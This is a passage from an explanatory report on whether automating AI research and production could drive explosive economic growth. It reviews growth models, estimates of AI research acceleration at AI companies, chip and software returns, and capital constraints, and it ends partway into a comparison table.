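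If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the earlier test still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If they only keep up with technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate once rather than indefinitely. An explosion in this model requires returns above 1, but they may not be enough.

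AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and share its code and notes immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. He also expects later systems to think more differently from one another than today's copies do, which would reduce duplicated work. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit on the number of agents that can usefully work on a problem at once rises. One test would be to give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and see when extra agents stop helping.

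A shortage of skills can limit progress in much the same way as a shortage of tools. Suppose that two steps each account for half the compute a model needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the compute for that step to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress is fast on one part of the problem until another part limits it.

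### Data

Companies trained their early language models mainly on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Training examples written by experts help less as AI overtakes the experts.

In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own training data. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. Much AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether the new version is faster. Biology suits it less well, because the answer may have to come from a slow, expensive experiment. A shortage of data might therefore barely slow the software loop but greatly limit what the resulting AI can do in other fields.

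### How far automation has come by late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Full automation is still some way off. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

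AI speeds up research less than it increases code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, considers a researcher who used to spend half the time coding. If AI speeds up only the coding, standard economic formulas suggest about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer programs than necessary or programs that nobody much needs. With Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, the company's research as a whole would then go about 1.7 times as fast.

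METR also measured progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other ways of analysing the data range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

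METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

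Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's report, that Anthropic has already met it.

Algorithms have also improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That is an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. The estimates they collect for the whole process of building a model are higher, ranging from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

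### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even if AI doubles the speed of AI research, the feedback loop between better AI and faster research may be too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which the numbers of people and chips stop growing. While AI does only part of the research, better software raises total research effort less than proportionally, so returns to research effort slightly above 1 are not enough to sustain the acceleration.

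The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining the results of many tests into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, research effort would also have to double over those 4.5 points for acceleration to sustain itself, a gain of about 15 percent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If their reports are accurate, productivity rose 9 percent with each point, well below the threshold.

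The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) has also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing.

But the threshold is uncertain too. If the returns are 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8 percent per point, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

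### From better AI to higher GDP

AI could become very good at improving AI without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities. A rapid acceleration might therefore produce AI that excels at programming and mathematics but improves much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

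Even broadly capable AI raises output only when people use it, and the wider economy has to supply whatever software cannot. Use also strengthens the feedback loop, because AI companies can spend the revenue on more chips. So far, the measured effect on other businesses is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, a gain that an economy growing at 25 percent a year would make in about two weeks.

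## When automated research speeds up the whole economy

The whole economy speeds up only if AI produces goods and services or invents things other than AI, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows what standard growth theory implies when machines take over research tasks.

### Machines as researchers

Machines already do part of research tasks such as sequencing genomes, ordering supplies, finding data and solving equations. Aghion and colleagues model research as a set of tasks, with people doing some and capital, here meaning machines and computers, doing the rest. The effect of further automation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

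They consider an elasticity below one the natural case. A shortage of any task then limits the total, however plentiful the others are. If machines take over another batch of tasks and automation then stops, researchers move to the tasks that remain. Discoveries come faster for a while, but in the long run technology grows no faster than before.

Suppose that machines take over the same fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. When the share left to people falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, each remaining task gets twice as many researchers, and when it falls to 2.5 percent, that number doubles again. As long as machines don't become the scarce input themselves, a fixed research staff then has the same effect as one that grows exponentially, and economic growth is permanently higher but steady.

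A singularity becomes possible once machines do every research task. Leaving out constants, the idea production function is then

growth of A = K × A^(−β)

where K is capital. This creates the same feedback between ideas and output that Davidson describes. If β is below 1, the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is above 1, growth gradually fades.

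The singularity can be a long way off. If K rises in step with A, the singularity arrives in 1 / [(1 − β) × the starting growth rate] years. With β at 0.5 and technology initially growing at 2 percent a year, that is 100 years, and growth does not reach 25 percent until year 92.

The estimate of β for the American economy is about 3.1, far too high for an explosion of this kind. AI might lower it somewhat, because research gets harder partly as people have to spend more years learning what others have already discovered, and an AI could absorb much more of that knowledge than a person can. But Aghion and colleagues point out that if the easy discoveries are running out, better researchers would not change that, just as better fishermen do not change "what is in the pond".

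They also found a case in which a singularity does not require machines to do everything. It needs an elasticity of exactly one, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. More of one task can then always make up for less of another, although each addition helps less than the last. With the usual role for technology in production, a singularity occurs if

(share of research tasks automated × returns to research) ÷ labour share > 1

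With American returns of 0.32 and a labour share of 0.6, the left side is only 0.53 even when machines do all the research. They would also have to take over almost half of the work that people do in production, enough to bring the labour share down to 0.32. (The last step of the published proof was wrong. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and Charles Jones has since posted another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model.)

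Even an extremely intelligent AI would not necessarily get around these limits. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own performance at cognitive tasks without limit. If production also needs physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the AI can also invent ways to raise productivity at the physical tasks without limit.

Fast research may even discourage further research. Suppose AI can do the first step of every innovation but people have to do the second. As AI speeds up the first step, a better product replaces each new one sooner, so companies earn less from paying people to do the second step. In the extreme case, where innovations follow one another instantly, the private return to human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. Full automation would avoid this problem because no step would depend on paying people.

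### Software, chips and money

Research in general has low returns, but the two technologies that AI runs on have improved much faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include both in a model of the whole economy. In this working paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in May, they distinguish four kinds of work:

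- Software research reduces the computation that an AI needs to do a given job.
- Chip research increases the computation that a dollar buys.
- General research raises TFP in the rest of the economy.
- Production supplies goods and services.

The amount of work AI can do, measured as a number of AI workers, depends on how much money people spend on chips, how much computation each dollar buys and how efficiently the software uses that computation. Doubling any one of the three doubles the number of AI workers.

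In the technological loop, AI workers improve software and chips, which makes it possible to run more AI workers. Better software lets the same chips run more of them, and better chips let the same budget run more. The additional workers can do research in either field, so progress in one also helps the other.

In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and people invest part of the increase in chips that run more AI workers. AI workers in production raise output directly, while those in general research raise it by making the whole economy more productive. Economies have always reinvested part of their output, but ordinary machines need people to run them, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. AI weakens this limit because it lets capital do work that previously required a person.

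A small version of the economic loop already operates inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that the companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which pays for more chips, although investors still finance most of their spending. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their model, that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. World output has grown by only about 3 percent a year, so nearly all of the extra computing power has come from better chips and from spending a larger share of output on them. That share cannot rise indefinitely, so in the long run spending on chips can grow only as fast as output.

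### How much automation an explosion needs

To see how the loops combine, suppose AI does 10 percent of the tasks in every kind of work and the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent. Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so effective research input rises by 0.1 percent in each field.

Returns to software research are about 1, so software eventually becomes 0.1 percent more efficient and the same chips can run 0.1 percent more AI workers. Returns to chip research are about 5, so chips improve by 0.5 percent. General research raises TFP by 0.032 percent. Dividing by the labour share of 0.6, as in the earlier growth calculations, gives 0.053 percent more output once people have invested in more machines and buildings. Production rises by 0.1 percent once investment has caught up. If spending on chips rises in proportion to output, the four effects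 together add another 0.75 percent to the number of AI workers.

That 0.75 percent leads to a further 0.57 percent, then 0.43 percent, and the additions die away. If the first round had added more than 1 percent, each later round would have been larger than the one before. Growth therefore becomes explosive if

(1 × software) + (5 × chips) + (0.53 × general research) + (1 × production) > 1

Each name stands for the share of human tasks in that kind of work that AI has taken over. The table applies the condition to several cases and lists the simulated time to a singularity where Davidson and colleagues give one.

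| What AI takes over | Software | Chips | General research | Production | Sum | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All general research | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | none |
| All software research | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | on the boundary |
| 20% of chip research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | on the boundary |
| 13.3% of everything | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.00 | on the boundary |
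| 15% of everything | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% of everything | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 | about 6 |

Automating slightly more than 13.3 percent of everything, or 20 percent of chip research alone, is therefore enough for explosive growth. Automating all software research puts the economy exactly at the boundary, so a little automation anywhere else would make growth explosive. Automating all general research, from medicine to materials science, adds less to the sum than automating 11 percent of chip research.

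AI companies may already have automated some of the research required. Anthropic credits lightly supervised AI with 26 percent of its research and development. If that share held for all software research, it would contribute 0.26 to the sum, and automating 15 percent of chip research would then bring the sum to 1. But one company's estimate is weak evidence about the whole field, and tasks that still need supervision are not fully automated.

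### Growth below the threshold

Automation raises growth well before it reaches 13 percent. If AI takes over the same share f of every kind of work, and the human workforce grows at the same rate in all of them, the condition implies that automation multiplies the long-run growth rate by

(1 − f) ÷ (1 − 7.53f)

where 7.53 is the sum of the four weights. On this formula, growth doubles when AI does about 7 percent of tasks. Davidson and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 8 percent.

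The formula also shows that, in this model, growth of 20 to 30 percent a year would almost certainly be a stage that the economy passes through. If growth starts at 3 percent, AI has to do 11.5 percent of tasks to raise it to 20 percent, and 12.1 percent to raise it to 30 percent. Automation would have to stop within that narrow range for growth to settle at 20 to 30 percent. Growth would stay far lower if automation stopped slightly below the range, and would keep accelerating if automation went slightly above it.

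### The weight on chip research

Chips have a weight of 5 because they have improved quickly relative to the research devoted to them. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 35 percent a year. The research that Bloom and colleagues counted grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or nearly 7 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives returns of 5.

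In their column, Davidson and colleagues say that automating a chip-research task is about ten times as powerful as automating a task in the production of final goods, but the weights in the paper give a ratio of five. They may have meant to compare chip research with general research, for which the ratio is just over nine.

The low threshold depends heavily on the returns to chip research. Luk (2025), in *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, raised this problem when commenting on an earlier draft for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. If the returns are 2, the share of all tasks that AI has to take over for a growth explosion rises from 13 percent to about 22 percent. By the same arithmetic, it is 28 percent if the returns are 1, and 40 percent if chips stop improving altogether.

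There are good reasons to doubt that the returns will stay at 5. Transistors cannot keep shrinking forever, and the number of transistors on a chip is only a rough guide to how much AI computation a dollar buys. Chipmakers also spent more and more on factories and equipment over the decades the figure covers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that investment.

The estimate for software is uncertain, because it comes from other fields and the estimates for AI vary widely, but it has less effect on the overall threshold. With returns to software research anywhere from 0.7 to 1.9, the threshold for automating everything equally stays between 12 and 14 percent. The returns matter much more if AI automates only software research. At 0.7, even full automation leaves the sum below 1, while at 1.9, automating a little over half of software research raises it to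 1.

### From the threshold to a date

The condition shows whether growth explodes but not when, because it depends only on the returns to research, λ/β. Halving both λ and β leaves the returns unchanged but doubles the time to a singularity in a simple research loop. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

Growth is much faster in their simulations, which they matched to recent trends in AI progress. Automating 15 percent of all tasks leads to a singularity in about 16 years, and automating 20 percent does so in about nine. Automating all software research and 5 percent of everything else takes about six years, even though the weighted shares add up to less than when 20 percent of all tasks are automated. This is probably because software already improves very fast, so a feedback loop concentrated there speeds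 up sooner.

Davidson and colleagues count growth above 200 percent a year as the singularity. At that rate, output more than triples in a year. This threshold is far above the 20 to 30 percent usually debated, but it doesn't require anything in the simulation to become infinite.

Growth would reach 20 to 30 percent a year only late in the acceleration. On a simple hyperbolic curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. If growth starts at 3 percent and passes 200 percent after six years, it reaches 20 percent only in the sixth year. Going from 20 to 30 percent then takes about four months, or about ten months if the whole process takes 16 years. The simulated paths may not follow this curve exactly, but if their shape is similar, governments and businesses would have little time at 20 percent growth before it went much higher.

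The starting point of the simulations is also implausible. Davidson and colleagues begin on a balanced growth path, where output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate. That path needs investment rates of 41 and 25 percent, which they call unrealistic. The United States invests a little over a fifth of its output. The investment rate does not appear in the condition for explosive growth, so the 13 percent threshold is unaffected. The dates are less reliable, because an economy that invests less builds up chips and other capital more slowly.

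### The time each loop takes

In most models of this kind, each improvement can contribute to the next one immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this makes singularities look easier to reach than they are. Some loops in AI research, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take seconds. Designing a better training process takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

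Ord proves that a process made of separate steps can reach infinity by a finite date only if it completes infinitely many steps, so the time per step must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. For example, suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, so that each doubling of chip speed also doubles the researchers' speed and halves the time to the next doubling. If making a new chip could never take less than three months, chip speed would end up doubling every three months, and there would be no singularity.

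Ord expects acceleration to end in this way, at a very fast but steady rate, before progress eventually levels off. His argument is about the abilities of AI systems, but it also applies to the economic loop. If each turn of that loop doubled output but could not take less than three years, growth would settle at about 26 percent a year. So delays could hold an economy at 20 to 30 percent growth for a while.

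In Ord's analysis of continuous growth, a technology reaches a singularity if its growth rate rises in proportion to any positive power of its level. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of that level, growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite. Rising growth rates over a few years could fit either pattern, so they would not show that a singularity was coming.

These objections do not directly rule out the six-year result, because growth of 200 percent a year is finite. But at that rate, the economy would have to make large improvements to chips and put them to use within months. The simulated dates are therefore most credible for the early part of the acceleration, when software improvements can still produce most of the speedup.

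### Thirteen percent and the historical record

The 13 percent threshold looks low compared with how much work machines have already taken over. In 1900, about two in five American workers were farmers or farm labourers, and now fewer than one in fifty are. Machines took over most of that work, and much factory work, without causing explosive growth.

Part of the answer is that a tractor cannot help design a better tractor, while AI may improve both its own software and the chips it runs on. The assumption of an elasticity of one is also open to question. Davidson and colleagues take it from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Aghion and colleagues had already pointed out that Zeira's model implies automation should raise both the growth rate and the share of income going to capital, yet both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. One proposed explanation is that people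 invented new tasks for workers as fast as machines took over the old ones.

An elasticity of one means that human and AI work can replace each other quite easily. If AI does 20 percent of tasks and the number of AI workers rises a thousandfold, total output roughly quadruples, even if human work on the other 80 percent stays the same. A further thousandfold increase quadruples it again. Davidson and colleagues accept that slow human tasks could hold output back, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

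Luk also asked how to reconcile the model with much lower forecasts. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by only 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He counted the savings on tasks that AI could take over within a decade and assumed they would not feed back into research. Davidson and colleagues study what happens in the long run if the savings do feed back, so a small effect in the first ten years would not by itself contradict their result.

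The strength of that feedback is largely unmeasured. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower than the software loop. Including it would require five more estimates, including one of how much GDP rises when AI becomes more capable, for which they found little direct evidence. They note that the economic loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms, if more capable AI raised output enough to pay for the computing power and data needed for the next improvement in AI.

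## Automated production and the growth of the capital stock

A better factory design adds nothing to output until someone builds the factory. The earlier calculation of the research needed for 25 percent growth assumed that capital grows as fast as output. Ordinary saving is enough for capital to keep pace when an economy grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, but not when it grows by 25 percent.

Suppose people save and invest a share s of output, and a share δ (delta) of the capital stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Capital then grows at the rate sY/K − δ. In steady growth, capital and output grow at the same rate, g, so

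capital ÷ output = s / (g + δ)

With 25 percent of output saved and 5 percent depreciation, an economy growing at 2 percent a year has about $3.60 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, while one growing at 25 percent has 83 cents. Saving more cannot close the gap, because keeping the ratio at 3.6 while growing by 25 percent a year would require investing 107 percent of output.

Technology would have to close the gap instead. Each dollar of capital, including houses, roads and power stations, would have to support $1.20 of yearly output, up from 28 cents. Owners could run factories through the night, engineers could design cheaper machines, and output could shift toward products such as software that need little equipment. In the standard production formula, with a labour share of 0.6, such a large fall in the ratio of capital to output cuts output per worker by 62 percent at any given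 level of technology. TFP would have to rise by an extra 79 percent to make up the loss. With returns to research of 0.32, that alone would take about six times as much research input.

Most of this extra burden falls in the early years. If output growth jumped from 2 to 25 percent overnight, capital would at first still grow by 2 percent a year. Capital growth would reach 12 percent after five years and 21 percent after ten. TFP would therefore have to grow by almost 24 percent in the first year, compared with 14 percent once capital has caught up.

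### When machines replace labour

If AI and robots can do all the work, people can build the workers along with the machines, and doubling the whole stock doubles output:

Y = B × K

K now includes robots and AI chips, and B is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. Growth is then s × B − δ, which is constant if s, B and δ are. The table gives the value of B needed for each growth rate, assuming 5 percent depreciation.

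| Share of output saved | B for 20% growth | B for 25% growth | B for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The American economy produces about 29 cents a year per dollar of capital. At that ratio (B = 0.29), growth would reach only 24 percent even if people consumed nothing. Growth of 25 percent therefore requires machines that replace workers and are also cheap relative to what they produce.

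### The price of an AI worker

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments for growth above 30 percent a year once AI can do most or all human work.

Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all forms of capital rise by 1 percent. In Davidson's feedback between output and ideas, growth accelerates if the sum of d and the returns to research is more than 1. With American returns of 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling all forms of capital has to raise output by more than about 60 percent. Growth could therefore still accelerate despite some shortage of land or minerals. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, calls this the paper's strongest argument.

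They also point to a large one-time gain. Suppose AI supplies practically unlimited work on 90 percent of tasks, and people move to the other 10 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output eventually rises a hundredfold. That averages 26 percent growth a year if spread over 20 years, but only 12 percent over 40 years. The size of the gain also depends on the AI's work being practically unlimited. If AI raised the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold.

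Their remaining argument needs no new ideas and no sudden burst of automation, only a fast-growing stock of AI workers. They start from a production formula for the United States in 2019, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital. Output was about $20 trillion, capital $70 trillion and the number of workers 180 million. An AI worker does the same work as a person and costs c dollars to build. Growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers and 30 percent into other capital. Output is then proportional to total capital, with

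B = 1,270 × c^(−0.7)

Leaving out depreciation, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if c is below $150,000 × s^(10/7).

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000, the cost of computing hardware that matches the human brain, which their best guess puts at the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. B is then 1.5, about five times the present American figure, so growth of 30 percent requires a saving rate of 20 percent and growth of 25 percent requires 17 percent. The United States already invests that much.

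Recalculating from the same inputs gives the same threshold, but the cost of $15,000 per AI worker is less certain. The chip the paper refers to cost about $30,000 and performs 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second in practice, which comes to $19,000 per AI worker and raises the required saving rate from 20 to 23 percent. The paper also mentions an energy bill of $30,000 over three years but leaves it out of the $15,000. Including it would raise the required rate to 38 percent. However, such a chip draws about 700 watts, so three years of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost closer to $2,000.

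Depreciation is a more serious omission. A chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year, and AI workers make up 70 percent of the capital in this model. If the rest depreciates at 5 percent, average depreciation is about 25 percent a year, and the saving rate needed for 30 percent growth rises from 20 to 36 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar adjustment in a footnote. They reply that some East Asian countries have saved 40 percent of their output.

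However, a chip can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. If one chip replaces four employees for that reason, the required saving rate falls to about 13 percent, even with depreciation.

The estimate for the brain could be wrong by much more. At 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and growth of 30 percent would require people to save their entire income. The calculation also leaves out robots. Adding a $100,000 robot to each AI worker would raise the required saving rate to 82 percent before depreciation, although a robot that worked around the clock could replace several people.

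Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. No such test covers everything a worker does, so the price of a complete AI worker is still unknown. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient models. If each frontier copy did the work of four people, 171 million copies would add the equivalent of about a fifth to the world labour force of 3.6 billion.

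### How fast industry could copy itself

Some industries can reproduce themselves much faster than others, and a single figure for capital obscures this difference. Machine-tool factories, unlike hotels, can make parts for more of their own kind. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, computes the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could expand. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. It assumes no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers.

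Each row of the table adds one more drag on growth to those above it. Binder gives continuous rates, converted here to yearly percentages.

| Drag on growth | Present operating hours | Wartime operating hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 84% | 134% | 297% |
| Robots and computing cost money | 75% | 120% | 253% |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 67% | 101% | 232% |
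| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 57% | 80% | 159% |
| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% | 77% |

Even the lowest figure, 26 percent, is within the 20 to 30 percent range under debate. This figure is based on the assumption that people keep for themselves roughly half of what could have gone into expansion and invest the rest, which is still far more than any rich country invests today.

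These rates are so high because the economy in the calculation would have a very different makeup from the present one. Construction would grow from 5 to 20 percent of output, and machinery from 1 to 17 percent. Houses, shops and hospitals, which use a lot of capital and produce no machines, would make up a smaller share of the economy. In the formula above, growth of 84 percent with everything reinvested implies a B of around 0.7, more than twice the American average.

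Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to mass-produce and works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at present operating hours falls from 75 to 39 percent. A tenfold increase is a demanding test for robots but less so for computing, because estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude.

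*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes how today's economy might get onto this path. Investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years (19 percent a year) and again in the next two (41 percent a year).

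Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse as machines made more of them. Steel, robots and factories could therefore double while world product grew much less. What industry could do also differs from what people would choose to do with it. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it on an online forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

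### Growth before full automation

Full automation would arrive gradually, and Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the world economy, to simulate the years before it. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks and do more work on each one, and the extra output pays for further investment. As AI takes over the last tasks, output becomes roughly proportional to capital, as in the formula with B.

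In GATE, AI improves only chips and AI software. The model leaves out one of the main channels in this debate, AI's effect on TFP in the rest of the economy, and holds that TFP constant. This probably makes its growth rates too low, though the assumption that a single planner with perfect foresight makes all investment decisions probably biases them upward. Faster investment also costs more in the model. With the default settings, expanding ordinary capital by 25 percent a year costs about 16 percent more than making the same investment slowly.

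Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that it passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. They then add three obstacles: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks and still exceeds 30 percent around full automation.

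These results depend on automation continuing. At GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6, even unlimited AI work on 30 percent of tasks would eventually multiply output only about 2.5 times. That equals four years of growth at 25 percent, so fast growth would end soon if automation stopped there. The default simulation produces high growth rates because AI takes over new tasks very quickly. The model shows growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

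The simulated investment is just as hard to believe. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Actual spending in 2024 was about $200 billion. The world saves about 27 percent of its output, so AI would have absorbed nearly all the money that otherwise goes into houses, roads and other kinds of capital.

Potlogea and Ho attribute the figure to the potential value of AI. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so an enormous investment would be worthwhile even if it brought AI that could do all their work only slightly sooner. Allowing for investors' doubts and for research benefits that companies cannot capture lowers the estimated AI investment to 15 percent of world product, still dozens of times the actual amount. They cannot identify the main cause of the gap, but take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

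That inference is weak. Investors may well have underestimated AI, but chipmakers could not have turned 125 times as much money into working chips within a year. A model in which such spending is optimal probably understates how hard it is to expand production quickly, which would also inflate its growth rates. GATE is more useful for showing that growth can speed up well before full automation than for predicting when or by how much.

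### Research or ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will contribute more by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research, although much of the public discussion of AI and growth focuses on scientists. They accept that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

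American output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. By one estimate, research and development accounted for only 0.4 percentage points of that, split evenly between private and public spending. About half of the growth came from workers having more capital. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing methods accounted for much of the rest. By the same set of estimates, 1 percent more labour raises output about five times as much as 1 percent more research.

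This accounting understates the contribution of research, because companies buy more capital partly when new technology makes it worthwhile. Dividing the contribution by the labour share of 0.6, as in the earlier growth calculations, raises it from 0.4 to about 0.7 percentage points, or from a fifth of productivity growth to a third.

Their figures also imply that an extra dollar would raise output more if spent on research than on labour in general. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so 1 percent more research labour costs about a twentieth as much as 1 percent more labour in general. If it raises output a fifth as much, it yields about four times as much per dollar. The true advantage is probably smaller, since some of the gain comes from laboratory equipment and the benefits take years to arrive. But even if the first million AI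 workers are most productive in research, the next billion may do most of their work elsewhere, because research has diminishing returns and there is far more ordinary work to do.

Erdil and Barnett's argument about revenue is stronger. A company that invents something keeps only part of the benefit, because others copy the invention and build on it, whereas a company that automates its own accounts department keeps the savings. AI companies therefore have good commercial reasons to sell the automation of ordinary office work first.

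They also expect AI to automate most ordinary jobs before it fully automates research. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or running complicated studies. An AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs too.

The argument about medical scientists has turned out to be partly wrong for research done on computers. Binder notes that by August 2026 AI was producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics and writing most of the AI companies' code. Most ordinary jobs had changed much less. The argument still holds for laboratory work, which makes up much of the research that raises productivity outside computing.

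Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that can replicate themselves from machines that can improve themselves. Self-replication can produce a high but constant growth rate, while self-improvement can keep raising the rate.

### Steady growth and passing growth

An economy could therefore stay at 25 percent growth or pass through it on the way to a higher or lower rate. The table compares several cases, with 5 percent depreciation and constant saving in those where machines do all production. It assumes that the mix of capital can adjust immediately, so the shortest times are illustrations rather than forecasts.

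| Set-up | Growth rate | Time between 20 and 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
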